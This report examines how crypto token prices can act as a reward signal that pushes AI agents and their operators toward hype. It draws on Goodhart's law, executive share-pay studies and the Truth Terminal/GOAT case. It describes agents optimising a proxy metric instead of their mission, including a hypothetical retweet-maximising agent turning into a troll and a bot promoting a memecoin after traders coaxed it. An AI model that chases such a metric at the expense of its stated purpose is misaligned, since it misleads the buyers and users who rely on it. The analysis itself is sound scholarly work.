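# Token price as a reward signal: why AI agents with their own crypto tokens drift toward hype

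## What an agent token is and how its price can reach an agent

An agent token is a tradable crypto token whose value the public ties to one AI agent or AI project. The agent or its makers may issue the token, or a stranger may issue it and buyers attach it to the agent afterwards. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, trace the market to October 2024, when a launch service called Virtuals Protocol began issuing agent tokens, and to the following month, when a trading agent called ai16z became famous. The combined value of these tokens peaked in January 2025, and by the middle of that year prices had fallen by 88 to 99%. For the wider category of AI tokens, *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found 1,837 listings under seven AI headings on CoinGecko, a site that tracks token prices, and after screening counted 979 tokens worth $16.03 billion in total. Much of that money has little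 to do with agents. Yu and colleagues started from a similar list and found mostly infrastructure, such as networks that rent out computing power.

A token price is a public score that changes by the minute, and someone close to the agent usually profits when it rises. The price can therefore act as a reward signal, meaning any measure that determines what an agent is trained, instructed, funded or selected to do more of. Agents also have a mission, a purpose that they or their makers state publicly, such as trading well or making art. If attention moves the token more than good work does, effort may shift from the mission to whatever draws attention. In this report, "drift toward hype" means that shift.

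### Wallets, tokens and pools

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly and no single party can rewrite. Assets on it are held at public addresses, and whoever has the secret key to an address can move the assets held there. A wallet is software that manages the key. An on-chain agent is an AI system that holds or directs crypto assets through a wallet.

AI agents vary in how much they decide by themselves. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistive, semi-automatic and automatic agents, and a project's own use of the word "autonomous" doesn't establish which kind it is. Of ten prominent projects that Yu and colleagues examined, only three traded with pooled funds. Four had public addresses that anyone could inspect, but even for those the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had started the transactions. Every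 agent has an operator, the person or team that runs it, writes its prompts and can edit, approve or discard its outputs. The blockchain does not record whether the operator or the AI system made a decision.

Agent tokens officially offer access to the agent's services, a share of its revenue and a vote on its development, but many work essentially as memecoins, according to The Block's *What are AI agent tokens?* (2026). A memecoin is a token that people trade for its joke, story or notoriety, with no claim on earnings. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) quotes and adopts the US Securities and Exchange Commission's definition, which includes the promoter's effort to draw an enthusiastic online community into buying and trading the coin.

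New tokens often start on a bonding curve, a formula that sets the price from the amount already bought, so each purchase makes the next one more expensive. Pump.fun, the largest memecoin launch site on the Solana blockchain, works this way and takes 1% of each purchase, according to *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026). Each trade also moves the coin's name to the site's front page, so a buyer gets brief publicity for the coin.

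On Virtuals, a token that reaches a set market value moves from its bonding curve to a liquidity pool. This is a pair of reserves, one of the new token and one of an established currency, which a program holds and against which anyone can trade. The ratio of the reserves sets the price. In the common design the program keeps the product of the two reserves constant:

$$x \times y = k$$

Here *x* is the amount of established currency in the pool and *y* is the amount of the new token. The price of one token is *x*/*y*, or *x*²/*k*. Because the price rises with the square of the currency reserve, even a modest purchase can move it substantially when the reserve is small.

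Suppose a pool holds 1,000 SOL (Solana's own currency) and 10 million tokens, out of a total supply of 1 billion. If a buyer pays in 100 SOL and there are no fees, the program gives the buyer about 909,091 tokens to keep the product of the pool's two balances constant.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SOL in the pool | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Tokens in the pool | 10,000,000 | 9,090,909 |
| Price of one token, in SOL | 0.0001 | 0.000121 |
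| Market capitalisation, in SOL | 100,000 | 121,000 |

The purchase of 100 SOL raised the price by 21% and market capitalisation (the price multiplied by the number of tokens) by 21,000 SOL. With ten times the reserves on both sides, the same purchase would have raised the price by only 2%.

Nobody can collect that 21,000 SOL. Suppose someone owns a tenth of the supply, 100 million tokens. At the market price, the holding rose from 10,000 to 12,100 SOL. But selling it all into the pool at once would have fetched about 909 SOL before the purchase and about 1,008 after it, so the holder's real gain is roughly the 100 SOL that the buyer put in. A holder who buys the token merely to push up its price therefore gets nothing extra out of the pool, and any profit has to come from money other people bring in. This is why promotion matters so much in these markets, and why the classic fraud is the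 pump and dump, in which holders raise the price through promotion or coordinated buying and then sell to the people they drew in.

Mongardini and Mei identified 72 episodes, across 40 memecoins, in which a few purchases in a thin liquidity pool raised the price. The median amount spent was $54, and in half of the episodes the price rose by more than 500%. The low spending partly reflects their method, which searched for price jumps on little trading, and most of the targets were old, neglected tokens. A famous agent's token trades in deeper pools, so moving its price costs more. Still, when $54 can multiply a token's price, that price is weak evidence about the project behind it.

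### Who gains when the token rises

The simplest way for an agent to gain from a token's price is to own some of the token. The best-known example is the agent Truth Terminal. According to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025), it was given a wallet containing a memecoin called GOAT and promoted the coin until the holding was worth over $1 million. Anyone can send tokens to a public address, and a trader who has just launched a token has an obvious reason to send some to an agent with a large audience.

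Trading fees are another source of income, and on Virtuals Protocol they help fund the agents. Fees depend on how much people trade, whichever way the price is moving. A scandal that sets off a rush of selling can bring in as much as good news, at least for a while. An operator who relies on fees therefore has reason to want heavy trading of any kind, unlike one who holds tokens and wants the price to rise.

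A rising token price can also bring new funding into the treasury, the assets that an agent or its project holds and can spend or trade. In the ten projects whose treasuries Yu and colleagues tabulated, treasury value nearly always peaked after the token did, often by days or weeks. They conclude that capital flowed in after speculation had peaked. The timing is consistent with that, but part of the later peak could come from other tokens in the treasury rising in price, without any new money.

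### Four channels from price to behaviour

None of this yet says how a price could change what an agent does. There are four channels, and they call for different evidence.

The price can reach an agent most directly through the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it produces an output. An operator can write the goal into it ("raise the value of your token") or simply include the current price. ElizaOS, the open-source framework that grew out of ai16z, has standard components for supplying such data. According to Yu and colleagues, components called Providers insert wallet balances, price feeds and past conversation into the prompt. The model then chooses an action, such as a token swap, and components called Evaluators update a lasting memory. A post that went well last week can therefore shape this week's prompt without any change to the model. Price data in a prompt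 is only weak evidence that an agent is being steered to raise the price, since a trading agent needs prices to trade. An explicit target is more worrying. Marino and Juels give the example of an agent told to maximise retweets, which might find that the most efficient method is to be a toxic troll.

Price could also act through training, which adjusts a model's internal weights so that outputs that scored well become more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained with a different score, which came from a proxy reward model, a second model that estimates the quality of an answer. The paper describes how, if good answers happen to be long, such training can produce longer answers that are no better. A token's price could replace that score, and posts like those that preceded a price rise would become more frequent. But someone would have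 to connect the price to the training process, and a developer on ElizaOS normally picks an existing language model to run the agent. For agent tokens, training on price is best treated as a possibility that needs direct evidence in each case.

The price can also reach an agent through its operator, even if the model has no price data and no instruction about the token. Suppose the operator watches the chart, notices that strange posts did better than sober ones, rewrites the prompt to get more of them and publishes only the strangest drafts. The operator has responded to an ordinary financial incentive, though from outside the agent seems to have learned showmanship. Economists model this kind of incentive when they study how people split effort between tasks that pay and tasks that don't. The Block reports a stronger suspicion, that humans control some successful agents behind the scenes.

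Selection doesn't require any single agent to change. Many agents launch, some flashier than others. Those whose tokens rise attract money and imitators, while the rest run out of funds or lose their operators' interest. After a few rounds, the surviving agents are flashier on average.

Spore.fun turned this into an explicit rule. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a blockchain project, built it on the Eliza framework as a contest in which agents bred and died according to the value of their tokens. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could "give birth" to two child agents once its fully diluted valuation (the token price multiplied by every token that will ever exist) reached 500,000, presumably in dollars. An agent whose valuation fell below a certain level "died", and its remaining assets went back to its parent. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) presents the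 project as an evolution experiment in an open environment, and *Conversable Complexity* (2026) likewise notes that its selection pressure came from markets and online attention instead of a fixed benchmark. The rules did not require an agent to do anything useful. It could meet the breeding threshold by offering a good service or by being briefly notorious, and in a thin market, purchases by one friend with some SOL might have been enough. Alongside these automatic rules, holders of the parent's token influenced the design of its children by voting on what they would be like.

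Only the prompt and training channels require the agent itself to aim its outputs at the price. Through the operator or through selection, the price can produce a hype-seeking agent even if the model has never processed any figures about its token. Promotional posts are therefore weak evidence about the model's goals.

### Goodhart's law

If buyers choose a trading agent's token because the agent trades well, a rising price is a fair reward. The standard reason to doubt that price will keep tracking an agent's mission is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as occurring when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship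 between a goal and its proxy, the measure that stands in for the goal. They distinguish four variants.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise. An investor who funds the agent with the highest token price out of a hundred will probably get a fairly good agent that also got lucky with attention, and its work will tend to be worse than the investor would expect from the price. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the mildest variant, because the highest score is still the best bet.

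That reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the measure, *G* the goal and *ξ* the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the damage is slight. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, enormous errors are not especially rare, and *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score tends to mean a worse result. The ten tokens in Yu and colleagues' table had peak market values between about $428,000 and $2.7 billion, and it is hard to believe that the quality of the agents' work varied by a factor of six thousand. Ten tokens can't establish a power law, but this spread makes a normally distributed discrepancy look less likely.

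The *extremal* variant concerns scores far outside the range in which the proxy once worked. Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, had a token worth $22.7 million at its peak, while the assets it managed never exceeded $2,244. The token's price might have reflected trading results if the token had been worth twice the assets, but at ten thousand times the assets, buyers must have been paying for something else. Yu and colleagues attribute such ratios to speculation on a story.

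A *causal* Goodhart effect arises when someone raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. Suppose useful agents do tend to have rising tokens. An operator who spends treasury money on the agent's own token will raise its price, as the 100 SOL did in the pool above, without making the agent more useful. *Goodhart Taxonomy* identifies the causal variant by the fact that it disappears if one only selects cases where the proxy is already high and does not intervene to raise it. This particular error therefore affects an operator who pumps a token but not an investor who picks from a list of them.

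The *adversarial* variant involves other parties with their own goals. Some traders fake demand for a token by selling it back and forth between wallets they control, which is called wash trading. Mongardini and Mei point out that DexScreener, a site that tracks new tokens, ranks them by trading volume, so fake trades move a token up the list. A fund that picked agents by trading volume would reward the traders who faked it.

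Manheim and Garrabrant also put what they call the cobra effect under this heading, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Someone pays an agent according to a metric, so the agent adds the metric to its existing goal and then finds a way to raise it that the payer had not considered. This is probably the closest fit for drift toward hype. The existing goal is the mission, the metric is the token price, and the overlooked way to raise it is spectacle. The model applies equally well if the "agent" is a human operator.

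Goodhart's law applies only when the price stands in for some other goal, and some tokens have no other goal. The Block notes that speculation is often an explicit purpose of an agent token. Marino and Juels mention a ready-made ElizaOS agent whose advertised job is to launch meme tokens and run viral campaigns for them. When such an agent produces hype, it hasn't drifted, because it is doing what its makers said it would do, though people may object to the hype for other reasons.

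### Four questions for each case

Anyone who claims that a token's price distorted an agent's behaviour must therefore first establish what the agent or its makers said its mission was, and whether they said so before the token existed. A mission announced after the price has risen may be part of the promotion.

"The price" of a token is often shorthand for a more specific reward signal, such as the value of a holding, fees on trading volume or a valuation threshold that triggers funding. These reward different conduct. A sell-off, for example, can raise fee income while reducing the value of a holding. The signal also has to reach someone who can act on it. A token that strangers launched, and that neither the agent nor its operator owns or follows, has no obvious way to affect the agent's behaviour.

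An action could have come from the model, the operator, or traders who bought, sold and promoted the token on their own account. Wallet records seldom show which, because of the problem Yu and colleagues ran into. Prompts, rejected drafts and logs of who approved each transaction would be better evidence, but projects rarely publish them.

The last question, which enthusiasts and critics both tend to skip, is what changed after the signal appeared. An agent that posted crude jokes for months before it had a token and kept posting them afterwards has not drifted. A change in the token's price doesn't prove that the agent changed either. The tokens that Yu and colleagues followed mostly peaked within a few weeks of each other around the turn of 2025, which suggests that shared enthusiasm raised their prices together. If an agent's token tripled in price in December 2024, one would want to know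 how other agents' tokens did that month before attributing the rise to its posts.

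## Executives paid in shares: the closest studied precedent

Companies paid managers in shares long before AI agents had tokens. A chief executive who owns shares gains when the share price rises, just as an operator who owns an agent's token gains when the token price rises. In both cases, the price is an imperfect measure of the work. Economists have modelled share-based pay since the 1980s and have more recently measured some of its effects on executives' behaviour.

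### Two tasks and one reward

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model of the problem. It opens with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay gives teachers a reason to work harder, but also a reason to neglect whatever the tests miss, such as curiosity or skill in writing and speaking. In older models the worker had only one task, so pay could affect only how hard they worked. When the worker has several tasks, pay also affects how they divide their attention.

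In the model, a worker chooses an amount of effort *t* for each task, at a personal cost *C* that depends on all the efforts together. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate *α* for each unit of measured performance. The worker adds effort to a task until the last unit costs as much as it pays:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_i}$$

Suppose an operator owns $100,000 of an agent's token. An hour of mission work raises the expected price by 0.2%, which is worth $200 to the operator, and an hour of promotion raises it by 0.8%, worth $800. Time spent on one task doesn't make the other more tiring, and *h* hours at either one have a personal cost of 50*h*² dollars, so the marginal cost is 100*h* dollars an hour. The operator works on each task until its marginal cost equals its reward. That means two hours of mission work and eight of promotion, a 1 to 4 split in proportion to the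 rewards.

Holmstrom and Milgrom are more interested in tasks that compete for the same attention. Give the operator a fixed budget of ten hours, all equally tiring, and the result changes:

| Hours of mission work | Hours of promotion | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | $2,000 |
| 5 | 5 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 8 | $6,800 |
| 0 | 10 | $8,000 |

Each hour moved from the mission to promotion adds $600, so the operator moves them all. Mission work falls to zero even though the price rewards it, because promotion pays more. With separate costs, promotion takes nothing from the mission, so the operator would do the same two hours of mission work even if promotion paid nothing. Heavy promotion alone therefore doesn't show that a mission has suffered. One also has to know whether the two drew on the same hours, money or attention.

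The complete switch also depends on promotion returning 0.8% every hour. If followers tire of the promotion and the return drops below 0.2% after the sixth hour, the other four hours go to the mission.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker will happily put in a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind which task fills them. They apply this to a builder renovating a house, whose punctuality the owner can measure but whose care the owner can't. If the job is worthless without care, they prove, the best contract of the type they study pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality. Because the builder is indifferent between the tasks, even a tiny bonus would draw all his effort away from care. A builder with some pride in the work would resist a small bonus. For a token project, though, the result means that the size of the operator's holding matters less than whether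 anything else rewards the mission.

In the model, an employer can also protect a hard-to-measure task by restricting the activities that compete with it, which for an agent might mean a ban on posting about its own token. Or the employer can split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. For example, a project could pay its publicist in tokens and its engineers in salary.

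When executives are paid in shares, investors can change what that pay rewards. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between faster growth and higher profit margins as a multitask problem, in which investors may change how much emphasis they place on each. The 0.2% and 0.8% in the example would likewise change with the mood of token buyers.

### Inflating results for a market that expects it

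Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, built a model in which managers inflate results even though investors are fully rational, know about the inflation and discount for it. Discounting by investors therefore doesn't necessarily remove managers' incentive to inflate.

In the model, a company's natural earnings have a lasting part and a passing part, and investors see only the total. A good year might be luck, but it is also some evidence of good years to come, so the share price rises. The manager can secretly bring earnings forward from next year, for instance by skimping on service to clients or by charging high prices that will lose customers later. If the manager borrows *b* from next year's earnings, the earnings that investors see are:

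$$e_t = e^n_t + b_t - c(b_{t-1})$$

Here *eⁿ* is natural earnings and *c*(*b*) is the cost this year of having borrowed *b* last year. The first dollar borrowed costs 1 + *r* dollars a year later, where *r* is the return investors require, so it does no harm. Each further dollar costs more because the manager has to give up better and better investments, so the company is worth most when *b* is zero.

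The manager sells a fraction *π* of their shares at today's price and keeps the rest. Investors forecast future earnings partly from this year's, with a weight *α*₀ on the latest figure, so an extra dollar of reported earnings lifts the value of the shares by *α*₀/*r*. The manager borrows until:

$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1 + \frac{\pi\alpha_0}{r}\right)$$

If the required return is 10%, the manager sells a fifth of the shares, and the weight is 0.3, an extra dollar of earnings adds $3 to the value of the shares. The manager keeps borrowing until the last dollar borrowed costs the company $2.20 next year, whereas a manager who sold no shares would stop at $1.10.

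Investors can also work out how much the manager will borrow, and they subtract it from the reported figure, so the share price is right on average. But they can't see the borrowing, so they subtract the same amount whether or not it took place. A manager who reports earnings honestly therefore looks the same as one who inflated a bad year. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Managers and investors would do better if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't discount them, but then any manager could gain by inflating.

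An operator could fall into the same trap. Suppose buyers treat frequent announcements as a sign that a project is active, but discount each one because they know everyone exaggerates. An operator who goes quiet for a month to repair the software would get no credit for restraint, and the project would look abandoned. Hype may therefore continue even when buyers see through it.

Stein was arguing against the economist Michael Jensen, who held that managers become short-sighted when they care too little about the share price. In Stein's model, managers become more short-sighted as they care more about the current price (as *π* rises). The problem also grows with *α*₀, so it should be mild in a young biotechnology company whose current earnings reveal little about its future. It should be severe for an agent whose every post moves its token, if buyers treat posts as evidence about the agent's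 prospects.

Critics pointed out that share prices usually rise when a company announces new investment, which seems to leave managers no reason to cut it. Stein answered that short-sighted managers approve only projects with unusually high returns, so the projects they do announce are especially good news. He also expected the cuts to fall on spending that accounts don't show separately. Both points make the theory hard to test because they reconcile it with evidence that seems to contradict it, so it needs some evidence in its favour.

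### Shareholders who want the short-term price

The inflation in Stein's model is pure waste, so a sensible owner would want to prevent it. *Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) describes owners who would rather encourage it.

Their argument builds on the theory of bubbles in Scheinkman and Xiong's *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003). In that theory, investors disagree about what an asset is worth because each is overconfident. Pessimists can't easily sell short, that is, borrow a share and sell it in the hope of buying it back for less. Buyers will pay extra for the asset because they may be able to sell it later to someone more optimistic.

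For example, suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth $100. After news next month, each group will independently value it at either $120 or $80, with equal probability. There is a three in four chance that at least one group will value it at $120, so the higher of the two valuations averages $110. Competing buyers will therefore pay $110 today, $10 more than either group thinks the share is worth, because they can sell it next month to whichever group values it more.

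Now suppose the company takes on a spectacular project. Everyone agrees that it will lower the share's value to $95, but people will later disagree sharply about how it is going, and their valuations will end up at either $145 or $45. The higher valuation now averages $120. Shareholders who plan to sell gain $10 from a project that lowers the share's value by $5, so they would gladly pay a manager to choose it. Bolton and colleagues show that the best pay contract for these shareholders may reward the short-term price at the expense of long-run value.

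This weakens the usual remedy for misbehaving managers, which is to give shareholders more power over them. A vote among token holders would do little to discipline an agent if most voters hoped to sell within the month.

*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* sets out the opposing view. In a perfect market, impatient owners do no harm, because the share price rises before a long-term investment pays off and even someone who holds a share for a week gains from it. This is right as long as the price follows the company's real prospects. The paper also examines how that condition might fail, starting with price swings caused by trades unrelated to those prospects.

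There is some evidence for the speculative account. If speculative prices are partly responsible for short-term pay, easier short selling should reduce such pay. *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* found that companies gave their chief executives weaker short-term incentives after the US rule Regulation SHO removed constraints on short selling. This supports a link between speculation and pay, but a change in pay contracts doesn't by itself show that managers behaved differently.

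### What executives do when their shares vest

Researchers can't measure the effect of share pay just by comparing executives who own many shares with those who own few. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) explains that a pay contract depends on the company's circumstances. A board might grant more shares because it already expects investment to fall.

Vesting offers a way round this. Companies usually grant shares and options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) that the executive can't sell or use until a set date, when they vest. Many executives sell soon afterwards to avoid keeping so much of their wealth in one company. They therefore care most about the share price around the vesting date, which a contract fixed years earlier, probably before anyone knew what the company would be doing by then.

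*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2018) compared the total shares and options due to vest for the chief executive each quarter with the growth of spending on research and equipment. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, that growth was lower by an annualised 0.2% of the company's total assets, which equals 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. In quarters when more equity vested, companies also gave more optimistic earnings guidance, and analysts raised their forecasts.

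Stein's model predicts this pattern, but Edmans himself notes that it is difficult to show that such cuts reduce a company's long-run value. Some of the cuts may have been justified, since a manager might finally drop a wasteful pet project when the share price matters most.

A study of company publicity is the closer parallel to drift toward hype. In *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018) examined 337,547 news items that US companies released from 2002 onwards. They separated discretionary news, which a chief executive can time, such as product announcements and conferences, from news with a fixed date, such as annual meetings. Executives sold some of their shares in 57% of the months in which shares vested, compared with 32% for options.

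In months when they expected to sell shares, chief executives released about 0.57 more discretionary news items than the usual 2.79, an increase of 20%. Only positive news increased, and news with a fixed date did not change. Discretionary news fell in the month before vesting and the month after, which is consistent with executives delaying some announcements and bringing others forward. There was no effect in a placebo test that moved the vesting dates six months later, or in months when the only options vesting were worthless at the current share price.

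Most vesting months look much like any other month. The 20% figure estimates how an expected sale affects news, and vesting raises the chance of a sale in that month by only about 11 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.06 extra items in an average vesting month, or 2% of the usual number. An earlier version, by Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2014), reported 5% more discretionary news in vesting months than in the months before. That figure is higher partly because the months before are unusually quiet.

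The news did move prices, at least for a while. The researchers measured how far each share rose beyond what the movement of the whole market would predict:

| Days after the news | Vesting months | Other months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31% | 0.16% |
| 16 | 0.40% | 0.29% |
| 31 | 0.25% | 0.19% |

Half of the first sales came within five days of the announcement. Edmans and colleagues put the average gain to a chief executive at $21,040 a year, which is 0.40% of the $5.26 million of equity that vests in an average year. They assume that the company makes one additional announcement in every vesting month and that the executive sells all the vested equity near the peak, so the usual gain is probably smaller. They don't claim to have found a serious conflict between executives and shareholders. But executives apparently rearranged company publicity for sums that were tiny compared with their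 pay, and doing so was legal and took little effort.

Edmans and colleagues cite work by Ladika and Sautner, who found that investment fell after an accounting change led some companies to let options vest early. This supports the investment result with a different source of variation in vesting. The evidence on whether investors notice is mixed. In a 2013 version of the investment study, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that the market reacted less when a company narrowly beat analysts' forecasts while its chief executive's equity was vesting, as if investors suspected the reason. In the news study, investors reacted more strongly in vesting months and did not discount news from executives who had timed announcements before. Perhaps investors have learned to distrust a narrow beat, a well-known trick, but haven't thought to look up vesting dates when they read a product announcement.

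### Longer vesting, clawbacks and disclosure

One remedy is to make executives wait longer before selling, which lowers Stein's *π*, the share of the holding that the manager sells at today's price. Ladika and Sautner's result suggests that waiting periods protect investment, since investment fell when companies shortened them. But the shares in the news study had already taken an average of 3.2 years to vest, and the options 3.6. A long wait postpones when the executive cares about the price, and the incentive returns when the wait ends. Spreading the vesting over many dates would leave less at stake on each.

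A clawback is a rule that makes executives return pay, usually after the company has to correct its accounts. US stock exchanges now require listed companies to have one. It should discourage executives from reporting false profits. It doesn't cover most of the conduct described above, because a company that cancels a research project or announces a product in a convenient month has nothing in its accounts to correct. A clawback might even push a manager who wants a higher share price toward those legal methods.

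Disclosure has a similar weakness. Vesting dates are already public in the United States, but mostly in footnotes to regulatory filings, and Edmans and colleagues had to collect many of them by hand. A clear calendar of coming sales might make investors more sceptical. That wouldn't be enough in Stein's model, where investors already know exactly what the manager wants but would also need to see the manager borrowing from future earnings.

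Even that can backfire, as a case Stein describes suggests. Analog Devices, a semiconductor company, invested in young technology firms without reporting their losses in its own results, until new accounting rules required it to in 1985. Its annual investment in these firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987, while its spending on in-house research kept growing. This is only one company, and there could have been other reasons, but it cut a long-term investment after the rules made the cost more visible.

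Boards have also done little to stop executives from timing news. Edmans and colleagues checked whether executives did this less in companies with more independent directors, more institutional shareholders, more analysts or stronger shareholder rights, and found no difference in seven of eight tests. They suggest that boards have little reason to intervene because the practice is legal and costs the company so little.

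### How well the comparison holds

In Stein's model, the manager is restrained by the fact that a share is a claim on the company's earnings. Earnings brought forward into this year are missing from next year's, and a manager who still owns shares bears part of the loss. A memecoin has no earnings. Its promoter may exhaust the audience, but a promoter who has already sold has no reason to care. A memecoin also pays no dividends, so almost all of what the buyer pays for is the chance of selling to someone more optimistic, which was only $10 of the $110 in the example above. Tokens that share an agent's revenue or give access to a useful service fall somewhere between shares and memecoins.

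Short selling is often harder too, because a liquidity pool accepts only tokens that the seller already has. A pessimist who owns none must borrow some first. A small token may have no lenders, in which case optimists set its price.

Executives also face legal liability, which probably explains why the behaviour in the vesting studies is so mild. An executive who invents a contract risks lawsuits and prison, whereas one who announces a real contract two weeks late risks almost nothing. The studies therefore show what people do for a higher price when the law deters outright fraud. An AI agent can't be sued or jailed, and although its operator can be if identified, many operators work under pseudonyms.

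These differences all suggest that price should distort behaviour more around agent tokens than in large companies, as does the size of the rewards. A discretionary announcement raised a company's share price by less than half a percent, while small purchases in pools with little liquidity have multiplied the prices of memecoins.

The comparison is weaker for the software. In all of these models, somebody wants money and chooses how to get it. That describes an operator well, but it describes a language model only if a prompt or training has made the price its goal, and it doesn't describe selection among agents at all. Executives' promotional habits are therefore better evidence about what operators will do than about what AI systems will do by themselves.

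The method used in the vesting studies could also be applied to these agents. If a project publishes in advance the dates on which its team may sell tokens, those dates work much like a vesting schedule, and researchers could see the sales in wallets whose owners are known. Suppose the agent posted promotions more often before those dates and less often afterwards, while other agents did not. If the model had no information about the schedule, the most likely explanation would be that the person running the agent caused the change.

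## Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Truth Terminal is a language model that posts on X. In October 2024 a stranger named a memecoin, GOAT, after one of its jokes, and within six weeks the coin had a market capitalisation of more than $1 billion. The bot had been posting since the summer, so researchers can compare its posts from before and after the coin appeared. Its operator, Andy Ayrey, a design consultant and AI researcher from New Zealand, has talked fairly openly about his part in producing the posts.

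### The jokes came before the coin

Ayrey spent part of early 2024 having long conversations with Claude Opus, an Anthropic AI model, about subjects such as consciousness. He then set two copies of the model talking to each other to free up his evenings, and put their conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. Pirate Wires, an online magazine, counted 9,000 conversations in its 2025 profile of him. In one of them, the two copies invented a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene picture from the early internet.

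Ayrey next tried to train a model to imitate his side of these chats, but a coding mistake filled the training data with messages of his that had made Claude refuse. The resulting model was crude, funny and attention-seeking. Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, identifies it as a version of the openly available Llama 70B, and Ayrey estimated in that interview that about 500 megabytes of text had been enough to shape it. The bot's attention-seeking therefore came from a training accident, months before there was a token price to reward it.

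Ayrey gave the bot an X account in July 2024, according to Pirate Wires, though Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* dates the launch to June. The account gained 8,000 followers in its first week. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, was among its earliest followers. The bot posted a wish list that included its own processor and some "financial security", and Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. He later called this an unconditional research grant and said he owned no GOAT, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*.

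The bot's reply to his offer is the closest thing it has to a mission statement. It said it would accept money only if this fitted its core goals, which were to "make fart jokes, write poetry and think about the goatse singularity". The post shows what the public could read about the bot's purpose three months before GOAT, but it doesn't establish that the bot has goals, since a language model's description of its goals is only more output.

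Talk of a token also started that summer. During its exchange with Andreessen, the bot proposed a launch "with a twist", in which only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. Squiffs reports that users promptly began "farming" interactions by replying to the bot in bulk to qualify. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, give a slightly different account, in which the grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token.

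The prospect of a token led people to farm engagement with the bot before any token existed. Replies were therefore a poor measure of interest, and if Ayrey had used them to judge the bot's posts that summer, he would have been counting people who hoped to be paid. According to Squiffs, the farming then slowed until GOAT appeared.

### A coin for under $2

Around 10 October 2024 the bot posted about "Goatseus Maximus", a supposed new species of goatse. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes the bot's promise to keep "writing about it until I manifest it into existence". An anonymous Pump.fun user then created a Goatseus Maximus coin for under $2. CoinDesk (2024) reported that several people replied to the bot with the coin's address and the words "Manifestation complete", and that the bot began discussing it. Squiffs says that traders who had already bought GOAT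 coaxed the bot into discussing the coin, and that this led to a formal endorsement of "a funny meme that has people excited".

The price then rose very quickly. The later figures below come from The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, the podcast Unchained, and *Truth Terminal* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that reconstructs the events.

| Date in 2024 | Market capitalisation of GOAT | Reported by |
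|---|---|---|
| About 10 October, at launch | $4,000 | Squiffs |
| 11 October, before the bot posted about the coin | $1.8 million | CoinDesk |
| 16 October | $300 million | CoinDesk |
| About 21 October | $413 million | The Defiant |
| About 24 October | almost $880 million | Unchained |
| By 17 November | over $1 billion | *Truth Terminal* |

Pirate Wires gives the peak as $1.3 billion.

GOAT had risen 450-fold in value before the bot first posted about it. Some of the early buyers were presumably betting that it would endorse the coin. Nearly all the money came in after that first post, but the bot's posts weren't the only cause. On 15 October an X account that shares alarming stories about AI posted that a bot with $50,000 from Andreessen had "spawned" a coin worth $150 million. By the end of the day the price had doubled, DL News reported, while X users repeated the mistaken claim that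 the AI had created the coin. Ayrey corrected them, but the false story was more interesting than the truth, and the story was what attracted buyers.

### How Ayrey chose among drafts

A language model picks each next word at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce many different texts. An operator can generate several continuations, keep one, and generate several more from there. The drafts form a tree, and the published post is one path through it. Ayrey told Agnew that the bot works this way: "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions." He said he steered toward novelty.

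The Defiant reported that on 21 October 2024 he also said the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he doesn't insert messages into its prompts. The two statements are compatible because the model can write every word while a person chooses which tweets to post.

That is a lot of influence. Suppose one draft in ten praises a coin, and the operator looks at eight drafts before choosing. The chance that at least one of the eight praises the coin is:

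$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

An operator who wanted promotional posts could therefore publish them more than half the time without typing anything, and one who disliked them could nearly always avoid them. The bot's feed would look quite different under these two operators, even with the same model.

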